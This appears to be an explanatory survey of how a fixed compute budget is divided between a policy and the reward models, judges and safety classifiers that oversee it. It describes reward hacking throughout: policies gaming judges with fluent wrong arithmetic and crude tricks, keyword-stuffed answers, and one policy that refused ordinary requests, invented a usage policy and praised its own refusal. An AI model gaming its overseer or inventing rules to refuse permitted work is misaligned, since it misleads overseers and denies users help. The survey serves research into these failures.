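# Allocating a fixed compute budget between a policy and the systems that oversee it

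## Policies, overseers and what a compute ratio can mean

A large language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further to give useful answers. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. A short program can often score answers to arithmetic or coding problems. Usually no such program exists for essays or proofs written in prose, so developers use another model, called an overseer, to score them.

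Overseers take several forms. A reward model returns a number. A judge is a language model that gives its verdict in text, sometimes after pages of reasoning. A critic describes the flaws in an answer for a judge, a person or the policy to use. All of them run on the same kind of hardware as the policy and share its compute budget.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, describe how a developer can use a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The developer can train a larger policy, train a smaller one for longer, let it write more attempts at each problem, or provide better feedback. A policy with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) needs more operations for every token, or word fragment, that it writes, so the same budget allows fewer attempts and fewer updates. Running a learned overseer also uses operations, which reduces both further.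 In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, the best division of the budget changed with the size of the policy, the kind of reward and the test of success, so Wilhelm and Kao don't claim that any one split is always best.

### How a policy comes to exploit a judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on grade-school word problems with a frozen judge as the only source of reward. The judge was given the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was its confidence that the solution was right. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. After 57 training steps, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The judge, nearly five times the policy's size, accepted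 the answer with a score of 0.82.

Every judge makes some mistakes of this kind, and training rewards the policy for answers that cause them. With a weaker pairing, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy under a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the share of held-out problems on which the judge accepted the policy's answer rose from 0.68 to 1.00 over 150 steps, while the share answered correctly fell from 0.33 to 0.09. When Wang rewarded the same policy for correct answers instead, the share answered correctly ended at 0.32, so the collapse came from the judge, not the training recipe.

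The policy can learn to fool the judge without planning to deceive it. Wang used a common algorithm called GRPO, in which the policy writes a group of answers to one problem (eight in these runs) and the judge scores each. The algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. It raises the probability of a wrong answer as much as that of a right one with the same high score, and whatever earned the wrong answer its score becomes more common in the next round.

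A judge may have many blind spots, and the policy will not find them all at once. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) showed that two numbers predict which one it finds first: how often the policy produces a given kind of bad answer, and how often the judge accepts it. Their product is the rate at which that kind of answer earns reward. In 12 main runs that ended in exploitation, the kind with the highest product came first every time, while the kind the judge accepted most often came first in only six. In one later pair of runs, a kind that the judge accepted 61% of the time came before one that it accepted 90% of the time, because the policy produced the former several times as often.

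These tricks were crude, such as answering with a lone opening brace. The base policy produced them unprompted only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers had to add examples to the policy's earlier training data. The fluent arithmetic errors in Wang's runs appeared without this step.

### Training against an overseer and selecting with one

The older and still standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train the model to imitate good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, so only differences between scores matter. Last, developers train the policy to raise its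 expected score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model. A judge can replace the reward model in this last stage without new human comparisons.

Best-of-n uses the same overseer without training. The policy writes n answers to a question, the overseer scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

The two uses differ in when the overseer needs compute and how far its errors spread. An overseer used in training runs only until the policy is finished, and the policy can then answer millions of questions without it. But any habit the overseer wrongly rewarded is now in the policy's weights and persists wherever the policy is used. An overseer used at test time has to run on every question for as long as the system is in use. Each of its errors affects only one answer, and the number of candidate answers limits the optimization pressure on it.

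Leaving the weights alone still does not fully prevent gaming of the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that could only rewrite another model's prompt. The optimiser came to wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of keywords the judge rewarded, which raised the score without adding content.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and distance

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The proxy reward is the score the policy trains on, and the gold reward is a more trusted measure that the policy never trains on. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. It provided the preference labels for training smaller proxy models, then scored the policies trained against them.

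Exploitation, or reward hacking, occurs when the policy gains proxy reward through the overseer's errors rather than through better work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, better answers tend to get higher scores. Further optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the overseer's training data, which the overseer scores least reliably.

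Overoptimization is a narrower term for the stage at which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward rose and then fell. Wang's runs had no clear rise. No pairing of policy and judge gained more than 0.04 in average held-out accuracy at any point, and under the weaker judges accuracy fell well below where it started.

Researchers measure how far optimisation has gone by the KL distance between the current policy and the starting one. This is the average, over answers that the current policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. A distance of zero means no change, and a distance of 2 means that the policy's answers are typically about seven times as probable as they were at the start. The formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and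 colleagues found that reinforcement learning covers far more distance than best-of-n for the same gain in reward. This is because each reinforcement learning update starts from the last one, whereas best-of-n chooses among answers that the starting policy writes. The same KL distance therefore does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

"Gold" describes a judge's role in an experiment and does not guarantee its quality. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, as the gold judge. They trained one policy with 8 billion parameters against a much smaller judge that reasons before scoring. The policy's proxy reward from that judge and its gold reward both rose to very high levels while its answers became useless. When the researchers read the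 answers, they found that it refused ordinary requests, invented a usage policy that forbade them, and then praised its own refusal.

### Three quantities called "the ratio"

A recommendation such as "make the overseer half as big as the policy" can refer to three different things.

The size ratio is the overseer's parameter count divided by the policy's. Readers can work it out from the model names, which is probably why it appears so often. The overseer share is the fraction of all arithmetic operations that the overseer performs. It depends on the overseer's size, how much it reads and writes, and how often it runs. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the two models on a given task, and it means little unless the measure of ability is stated.

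Two judges tested in *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) show how these can differ. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, agreed with an automatic answer key on 87.8% of verdicts. Qwen3-14B, limited to ten tokens, agreed on 89.5%. Suppose each judge oversees a policy with 8 billion parameters that reads a 100-token question and writes a 400-token answer, and that the smaller judge writes 2,000 tokens before its verdict. A rough estimate of each model's compute is its parameters times the tokens it reads and writes, which leaves out the compute used to train the policy.

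| Judge | Size ratio | Overseer share | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasons first | 0.5 | 71% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, answers in a word | 1.75 | 64% | 89.5% |

Replacing the first judge with the second more than triples the size ratio, lowers the overseer's share of compute and slightly improves the overseer's ability. Under these assumptions, the small judge uses more compute than the other once it writes about 1,300 tokens.

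The size ratio can also differ from the hardware ratio in real training runs. Liu and colleagues used four machines to train the policy and another four to run the reasoning judge. When the policy had 8 billion parameters and the judge had 4 billion, the size ratio was 0.5, but the judge used as many machines as the policy.

Giving an overseer more compute does not always make it more capable. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that giving Gemini 3.1 Pro about four times as much reasoning left its agreement with the reference grades at 0.840, while the cost of 200 gradings rose from $7.07 to $28.61. But raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from minimal to the highest setting increased its agreement from 0.72 to 0.84.

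How much reasoning helps a judge also depends on the task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found that reasoning helped judges most in mathematics and coding, but Laddha and colleagues, in *SLMJury*, found that quick verdicts in mathematics were usually as good as reasoned ones or better. The most likely explanation is that the judges in *SLMJury* had the correct answer and only needed to match it, while those in *Reasoning Is Not Free* had to work out which of two responses was better.

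Size is also a poor guide to ability. Wang measured judges by the chance that they score a random correct answer above a random wrong one. On answers from the same 0.5-billion-parameter policy, a Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters reached 0.844, while a Llama judge with 8 billion, more than twice the size, reached 0.842. Another judge had 0.39 times as many parameters as its policy but solved 58.5% of the problems itself, compared with the policy's 61%.

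The capability gap between policy and judge can change sign during a run, even though their size ratio stays fixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) had the judge model solve the tasks itself to check that it was weaker than the policy. The policy started slightly below the judge's level and soon passed it.

### Why the best split is not obvious

One argument for giving the overseer little compute is that recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on this, because people who could not write an ideal answer can still say which of two is better. If the same holds for models, a small overseer can guide a large policy, and most of the budget should go to the policy.

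The argument assumes that the overseer judges ordinary answers, but optimisation changes which answers it judges. If a policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a judge accepts every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones, the judge will accept the one correct answer and about ten wrong ones. About ten in eleven accepted answers are then wrong, even though the judge is right 99% of the time, and reinforcement learning would make those wrong answers more common. This fits a result of Lyu and colleagues, whose policies exploited their judges only on hard problems, where an accepted trick was often the only rewarded answer in its group.

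Accuracy on a fixed test set can mislead a developer about how useful an overseer is. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges with accuracies of 0.979 and 0.933 on ordinary answers. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one of three. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar pattern for creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold evaluator was also a model that answers immediately, from the same family, which may have biased the result.

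Raychev and colleagues also found that making the judge larger kept improving the policy even after the judge was bigger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the best judge they tried had 14 billion. This counts against the idea that checking is so easy that a small overseer is enough. But they compared models by size rather than at equal compute and offer no rule for dividing a budget, so their result does not settle how to split compute between a policy and its overseer.

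Improving the overseer can also become expensive. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons used to train a reward model from 600 to 300,000, and the best gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Once an overseer is decent, a further gain of the same size takes many times more data, so a developer has to consider whether the money would be better spent on the policy.

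## Counting the compute each side uses

Nearly all of a language model's compute goes to multiplying numbers by its parameters and adding the products, so its compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the rules that researchers still use. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to read or write a token, which is called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, for a total of about 6N per token. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore uses about 16 billion operations on each token it writes and 48 billion on each token it trains on.

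For a mixture-of-experts model, N should be smaller than the advertised size, because each token passes through only a few of the model's many blocks and only the parameters in those blocks count. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it as a judge for a policy with 7 billion parameters. The judge is 4.3 times the size of the policy but needs fewer than half as many operations per token.

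### The cost of one training step

Wilhelm and Kao divided their fixed budget among writing answers, scoring them and updating the policy. Many recipes also run the answers through a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy, to measure how far the policy has drifted.

Suppose a policy with N parameters writes an answer of T tokens. Writing it takes 2NT operations, the reference pass takes another 2NT and the update takes 6NT, which makes 10NT before any scoring. A reward model of the same size reads the answer once, which adds 2NT and brings the total to 12NT, so scoring is about 17% of the compute. With a reward model 29 times smaller, scoring is less than 1% of the total.

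A judge that reasons in text uses more compute because it writes as well as reads. Developers often average several verdicts on one answer. The judge can read the answer once, store the intermediate results and reuse them for every verdict. If a judge of the policy's size writes eight verdicts of T tokens each, it uses 2NT to read and 16NT to write, or about 64% of the step's compute.

Some training algorithms need another model. *RPEG* (2026) lists six model runs in a step of PPO, the algorithm used in early reinforcement learning from human feedback. Four are described above. The other two run and then update a value network, which estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. (Papers on reinforcement learning call this network the critic, but it doesn't write critiques.) If the value network is as large as the policy, it adds 2NT for the forward pass and 6NT for the update.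 GRPO compares answers within a group instead of using a value network, and some PPO systems avoid most of the extra compute by having the policy and value network share all but their last layers.

| Overseer | Operations added | Share of the step | Share if the step also has a value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 29 times smaller | 0.07NT | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Reward model, same size | 2NT | 17% | 10% |
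| Judge, same size, one verdict | 4NT | 29% | 18% |
| Judge, same size, eight verdicts | 18NT | 64% | 50% |

The table counts the value network on the policy's side because it helps the algorithm learn from a score but doesn't supply one. Developers who don't penalize drift can skip the reference pass, which cuts the policy's side to 8NT and raises a same-sized reward model's share of the compute to 20%.

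When there is no value network, an overseer with s times the policy's parameters that processes m tokens for every token the policy writes uses a share sm/(5 + sm) of the compute. This share reaches one half when sm is 5, for example when a judge the same size as the policy processes five tokens for each token the policy writes, or when a judge half that size processes ten.

The previous section compared two judges without counting the compute used for training. In that comparison, the 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before judging used 71% of the compute. In a training step it uses about a third, because the policy's side also includes an update and a reference pass.

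### What the estimate leaves out

The worked example leaves out prompts, which can account for a large part of an overseer's compute. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical, legal and financial questions, using judges that checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. On the medical questions, these judges checked up to three criteria per call, made 4.3 calls per answer and processed roughly 5,500 tokens. The judges that evaluated the finished policies checked one criterion per call and reasoned for longer, making 11.6 calls per answer and processing 17,000 to 21,000 tokens.

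At these token counts, judging an answer can take more compute than everything the policy does in the step. One of the cheap judges, Gemma 4 31B, would need about 340 trillion operations per answer if it used all 31 billion parameters on every token. An 8-billion-parameter policy with no reference pass would have to write an answer of about 5,300 tokens to use as much. Reusing stored results for the repeated parts of the prompt would reduce the judge's compute.

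The 2N rule also leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. As a fraction of 2N, attention compute is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. In a model with a width of 4,096, attention adds about 2% at 1,000 tokens and 67% at 32,768. The rule therefore understates the compute used for very long reasoning, whether the policy or the judge writes it. Estimates also often omit the table that turns tokens into numbers. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that this can bias results for small models, which makes it a concern for very small overseers.

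Operation counts and running times differ the most. In the worked example, generating the answers takes a fifth of the 10NT operations, but *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts generation at more than 68% of running time. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when answers could run to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 or more. Generation is slow because a model writes one token at a time, and fetching its parameters from memory for each token takes longer than the arithmetic. Processors that finish their answers early also have to wait for the rest, and in one step the earliest sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

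Reading a finished answer is much quicker than generating one, because the model can process all the answer's tokens at once. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), generating a batch of answers took 181 seconds, while a forward pass of the same policy over the finished answers took 43 seconds, although the rule assigns about 2NT operations to each. The policy update took 160 seconds, fairly close to the predicted three times the forward pass.

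These timings give a rough idea of an overseer's share of time. Generation, a reference pass and an update take 384 seconds in total. A same-sized reward model that took as long as the value network's forward pass, 38 seconds, would use about 9% of the step's time, which is half its share of operations. A same-sized judge that wrote eight verdicts at the policy's speed would use about 79%. The judge's figure is probably too high, since hardware generates text more efficiently in larger batches, but counting operations clearly understates the share of time used by judges that write and overstates the share used by reward models that only read.

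Judging can take up most of the time in a training run. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a judge checked each criterion of a rubric in a separate call. Those calls took up most of a 26-hour run, even though the researchers had moved the judge to a fast outside service.

An overseer that holds half the processors may do much less than half the work, depending on how developers schedule it. Zhao and colleagues found that fixed assignments left processors idle because the amount of writing, judging and updating changes within each training step. When they moved processors between these jobs as demand changed, a cluster of 128 processors completed 1.5 to 2.05 times as much training in the same time.

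Prices can differ from operation counts even more. In the medical tests of Plesner and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 processed 3.9 times as many tokens per task as Gemma 4 26B but cost 296 times as much, $133.20 against $0.45 per thousand tasks. On the researchers' own hardware, the Gemma judge took about half a second to grade an answer on one H100 processor, or roughly 14 processor-hours for 96,000 answers. So a developer who pays for judges by the token may prefer a different overseer than a developer with a fixed number of machines.

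### Overseers in published training runs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's early family of models trained this way. The policies had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and a single 6-billion-parameter reward model scored them all. The reward model was 4.6 times the size of the smallest policy and 0.03 times the size of the largest. Under the counting rule, it uses 48% of the compute in a step with the smallest policy and 0.7% with the largest, excluding the value network.

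OpenAI considered a reward model with 175 billion parameters. It could reach a lower error on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value network. Using a reward model and a value network of that size would also have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models produced equally strong policies. OpenAI chose the ratio of 0.03 for practical reasons and did not compare different splits of a fixed budget.

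The compute used in a step doesn't include training the overseer, which took little compute for InstructGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. During training, the reward model ran once per answer, so nine answers took nine runs instead of one for each of the 36 possible pairs. Even if every prompt had nine answers and every text reached the 2,000-token limit, training would have taken about 0.25 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day). Scoring the 256,000 answers written during reinforcement learning would have added at most 0.07 petaflop/s-days.

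Together these come to about half a percent of the 60 petaflop/s-days that Ouyang and colleagues report for the reinforcement learning of the largest policy. Much of the 60 probably went to training on ordinary pretraining text. The team mixed in eight examples of it for every answer the policy wrote, and if each example filled the model's context, training on them would take about 50 petaflop/s-days. None of these figures includes the time of the roughly 40 contractors who wrote and ranked answers.

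For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Each started from a checkpoint of the chat model, with the last layer replaced by one that returns a score. Meta chose this starting point to give the reward models the same knowledge as the policy, since an overseer with less knowledge may reward invented facts. Two reward models of the policy's size use about 29% of the compute in a training step if both score every answer.

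Training the overseer may have taken more compute here than the reinforcement learning. Meta had about 2.9 million comparisons, including public datasets, and each of the two texts in a comparison averaged 596 tokens. One pass over all of them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model would take about 17 petaflop/s-days. A PPO run of 400 steps, with 512 answers per step and 800 tokens per answer, would take about 1.3 petaflop/s-days on the policy's side. The 17 is an upper estimate, because each reward model trained on a selection of the data. The 1.3 omits any value network and Meta's earlier rounds of training, in which the policy learned from the best of several sampled answers.

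People had supplied 1.4 million of those comparisons for Meta in weekly batches. The team kept collecting them so that the reward models would stay accurate as the policy changed. A developer who retrains the overseer to keep up with the policy pays for new labels and another training run each time.

An off-the-shelf judge doesn't require this compute but uses more in every training step. According to Zhao and colleagues, the later training of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 and Kimi-K3 used judges that reason before scoring. Recent experiments often use judges much larger than the policy. For policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, Plesner and colleagues chose open judges of 8 to 235 billion parameters and closed judges of undisclosed size.

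A developer can also train an overseer in advance. In *Unlocking the Critic*, researchers trained a policy and its value network with PPO for 800 steps, then froze the value network and used it to supply the reward in later training. Because the network no longer needed updates, each step took 421 seconds instead of 582. If the first 800 steps also took 582 seconds each, later training would have to run for about 2,900 steps to save as much time as they used. Those 800 steps also produced the policy from which later runs started, so not all of their compute should be counted toward the overseer.

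### Costs after training

The 2N rule also applies when the finished policy answers users. After processing about 15 billion tokens at that rate, the largest InstructGPT model would have used as much compute as its whole reinforcement learning run. An overseer that scored answers only during training uses no compute at this stage.

Counting serving compute matters when a developer chooses which model to enlarge. Suppose a policy later processes 100 tokens for users for every token it wrote in training. Serving then takes 200NT for each training answer, on top of 10NT for the policy's training and 18NT for a same-sized judge that writes eight verdicts. The judge's share falls from 64% of the training step to about 8% of the total. Doubling the size of the judge would add 18NT, while doubling the size of the policy would add 210NT. When a policy is heavily used, a large training-time overseer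 therefore adds relatively little to total compute, though the arithmetic does not show whether the larger judge would improve the policy.

Overseers used at test time add to inference compute. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same 2N rule to the compute used for checking, which therefore grows with both the number of answers and the number of checks on each. Companies have published some figures for safety checks, which look for harmful content rather than choose the best answer.

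OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents open reasoning models that classify text against a set of written safety rules. OpenAI uses a similar internal model, Safety Reasoner, to check its products. OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. This share may not last, because OpenAI often starts a new model under stricter rules and relaxes them later. To limit the compute used, OpenAI also runs small, fast classifiers to select which content Safety Reasoner examines.

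Anthropic reports its figures as an overhead, meaning the extra compute relative to running the policy alone. OpenAI's 16% of the total corresponds to an overhead of 19% on everything else. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of 23.7% for the company's first classifiers, which screened users' requests and the model's answers separately. A later version that screened them together had an overhead of 50%. By the 2N rule, a classifier half the policy's size would have about the same overhead if it processed each exchange once.

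Anthropic then cut the overhead to about 1% by running the larger classifier only on suspicious exchanges. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, screens everything first. It adds almost no compute because the policy has already computed those activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the final system adds less than a fortieth as much compute as the classifier that read whole exchanges, and an eighth as much as a two-stage system without probes. Those figures imply that choosing which exchanges to escalate had already cut the overhead to about 10% before Anthropic added probes.

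In a separate post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic compared a standalone classifier with an overhead of about 25% to one that reused most of the policy's own computation. The second classifier added only as much computation as one of the policy's layers, which in an 80-layer policy is an overhead of a little over 1%. It detected harmful content slightly better on held-out tests, although nobody had yet attacked it with prompts designed to defeat it.

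## How reward model size affects overoptimization

Counting operations shows how much compute a larger overseer uses, but not how much it helps. Gao and colleagues measured the benefit in 2022, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters answered prompts from the InstructGPT project, and the 6-billion-parameter gold reward model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, or 0.0025 to 2.5 times as many as the policy. By the counting rule, the smallest proxy would use less than 0.1% of the compute in a training step and the largest about 38%, excluding the value network and the reference pass.

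Gao and colleagues then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO. One of their questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten candidate answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest. That sentence had almost four times the proxy score of "A sponge", but its gold score was below the starting policy's average.

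### The two laws

Results for single questions were erratic, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in gold reward over that policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit well:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm is natural, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later.

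The researchers chose the formulas by trying several rather than deriving them from theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates per question, then tested it by predicting results for up to 60,000, a KL distance of about 10. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, and each tenfold increase in parameters lowered β by roughly the same amount. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit proxies of every size, so the benefit of a larger proxy came from its smaller β. In best-of-n, α also changed with size.

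More comparisons also improved the proxies, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and larger proxies needed almost as many comparisons as smaller ones to improve. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.684, barely better than the 0.686 from one pass, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. A developer with very few labels would therefore gain little from a larger reward model. However, Gao and colleagues note that other OpenAI results contradicted the finding that larger models need as much data as smaller ones to start improving.

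### Where gold reward peaks

The best-of-n formula describes a parabola with slope α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at distance d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score.) The reinforcement learning formula has slope α − β − β log d, so gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd.

For best-of-n, halving β doubles the peak gold reward. It also doubles d at the peak, which quadruples the KL distance. The table uses invented numbers to show how much sampling it takes to reach each peak, with α = 1 for both reward models.

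| Candidates per question | KL distance | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.87 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 | 2.50 (peak) |

With the weaker reward model, gold reward peaks at about 1,400 candidates per question, so the developer should stop there. The better reward model's peak is twice as high, but reaching it would take about 200 billion candidates per question, which is impractical. Compared with the weaker model, the better one raises gold reward by half at 1,400 candidates, but by less than a fifth at 16. A developer therefore gets the full benefit of a better reward model only if it can optimise the policy enough to use it.

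Reinforcement learning can go much further. In Gao and colleagues' runs, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that α is 1 and a larger reward model lowers β from 0.5 to 0.4. The peak moves from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5, and gold reward at the peak rises from 1.36 to 1.79. Reaching the new peak takes about 65% more training steps. If the developer stops at the old point instead, gold reward is 1.63, which captures more than half of the improvement.

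Penalizing a policy's KL distance from its starting point did not make up for a weaker reward model. At any given distance, policies trained with the penalty had about the same gold reward as policies trained without it, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Larger policies under the same reward model

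Gao and colleagues also trained a 6-billion-parameter policy against the 12-million-parameter proxy and compared it with the 1.2-billion-parameter policy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. Changing the size of the reward model therefore had a clear effect on overoptimization, while making the policy five times larger had almost none, even though it changed the ratio of policy size to reward model size fivefold.

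The result surprised the researchers, who had thought that a larger policy might exploit the proxy sooner or learn more from each training step. Instead, the larger policy had moved a shorter KL distance after the same number of steps. They tentatively explain this by treating reinforcement learning as Bayesian updating, in which the starting policy is the prior and the reward shifts probability among answers that were already plausible under that prior. On this view, a larger policy starts with a better model of how people write good answers but doesn't optimize harder against the reward model.

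Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. The gold labels came from a model in the same family as the proxies, so the gold score would not show any errors they shared. On the riddle above, the gold model scored an answer about potholes higher than "A sponge". Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and caution that the laws may not hold for policies that can.

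Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained much larger policies than Gao and colleagues did. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues also saw a smaller gain for the larger policy. Hou and colleagues did not measure the gap between proxy and gold reward, so their results don't show whether larger policies exploit a reward model more.

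Their experiments give a rough idea of how much a larger reward model helps. They trained the 9-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, sampling four answers per prompt. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 52.0 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one. By the counting rule, the larger reward model adds about 43% to the compute of a training step. Sampling 16 answers per prompt with the smaller reward model takes four times as much compute as sampling four, and the resulting policy scored 53.1. The larger reward model was the better use of compute here, though the differences are small and the estimate leaves out the compute used to train the reward models. But on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model produced better policies, perhaps because the larger one had fitted noise in the preference data.

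### Why gold reward turns down

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline in gold reward. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, so gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward (half as fast if the noise and the gold reward have equal variance), but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

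*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion. The reward models it examined rarely made extreme errors, and errors that are rarely extreme cannot cause overoptimization if they are independent of an answer's quality. Overoptimization therefore likely occurs because the errors are not independent of quality and the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad.

The errors that matter are at the top of the proxy's ranking. With 64 candidates, about half of the answers that best-of-n selects come from the top 1%. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proved that gold reward can fall as candidates are added only if, somewhere in the ranking, higher-ranked answers are worse on average than those below them. This can happen when the proxy scores bad answers less consistently than good ones. Then, with enough candidates, some bad answer scores above every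 good one by chance, and best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this starts to happen. Suppose that correct answers have proxy scores with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and that wrong answers have a lower mean μw but a larger standard deviation σw. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

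n = exp((μc − μw)² / 2(σw − σc)²)

The turning point is at about 7 candidates if the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it is at about 3,000. Both the exponent and the KL distance at the peak in the best-of-n law depend on the square of a ratio, so a moderate improvement in the reward model moves the turning point a long way.

At ordinary sample sizes, developers may rarely see a decline. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and found that declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. They also tested a reward model called Tulu on 500 mathematics problems, with 256 answers to each. Accuracy showed no clear decline when Tulu's input included the question. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy peaked at four answers and had fallen by six percentage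 points at 256.

A reward model that works well in best-of-n with a few dozen candidates may fail in reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further from its starting point. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) illustrates this with a proxy that ranks most answers correctly but reverses the order of the best ones. Results with this proxy look acceptable at small KL distances but collapse at larger ones.

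### Training without a separate reward model

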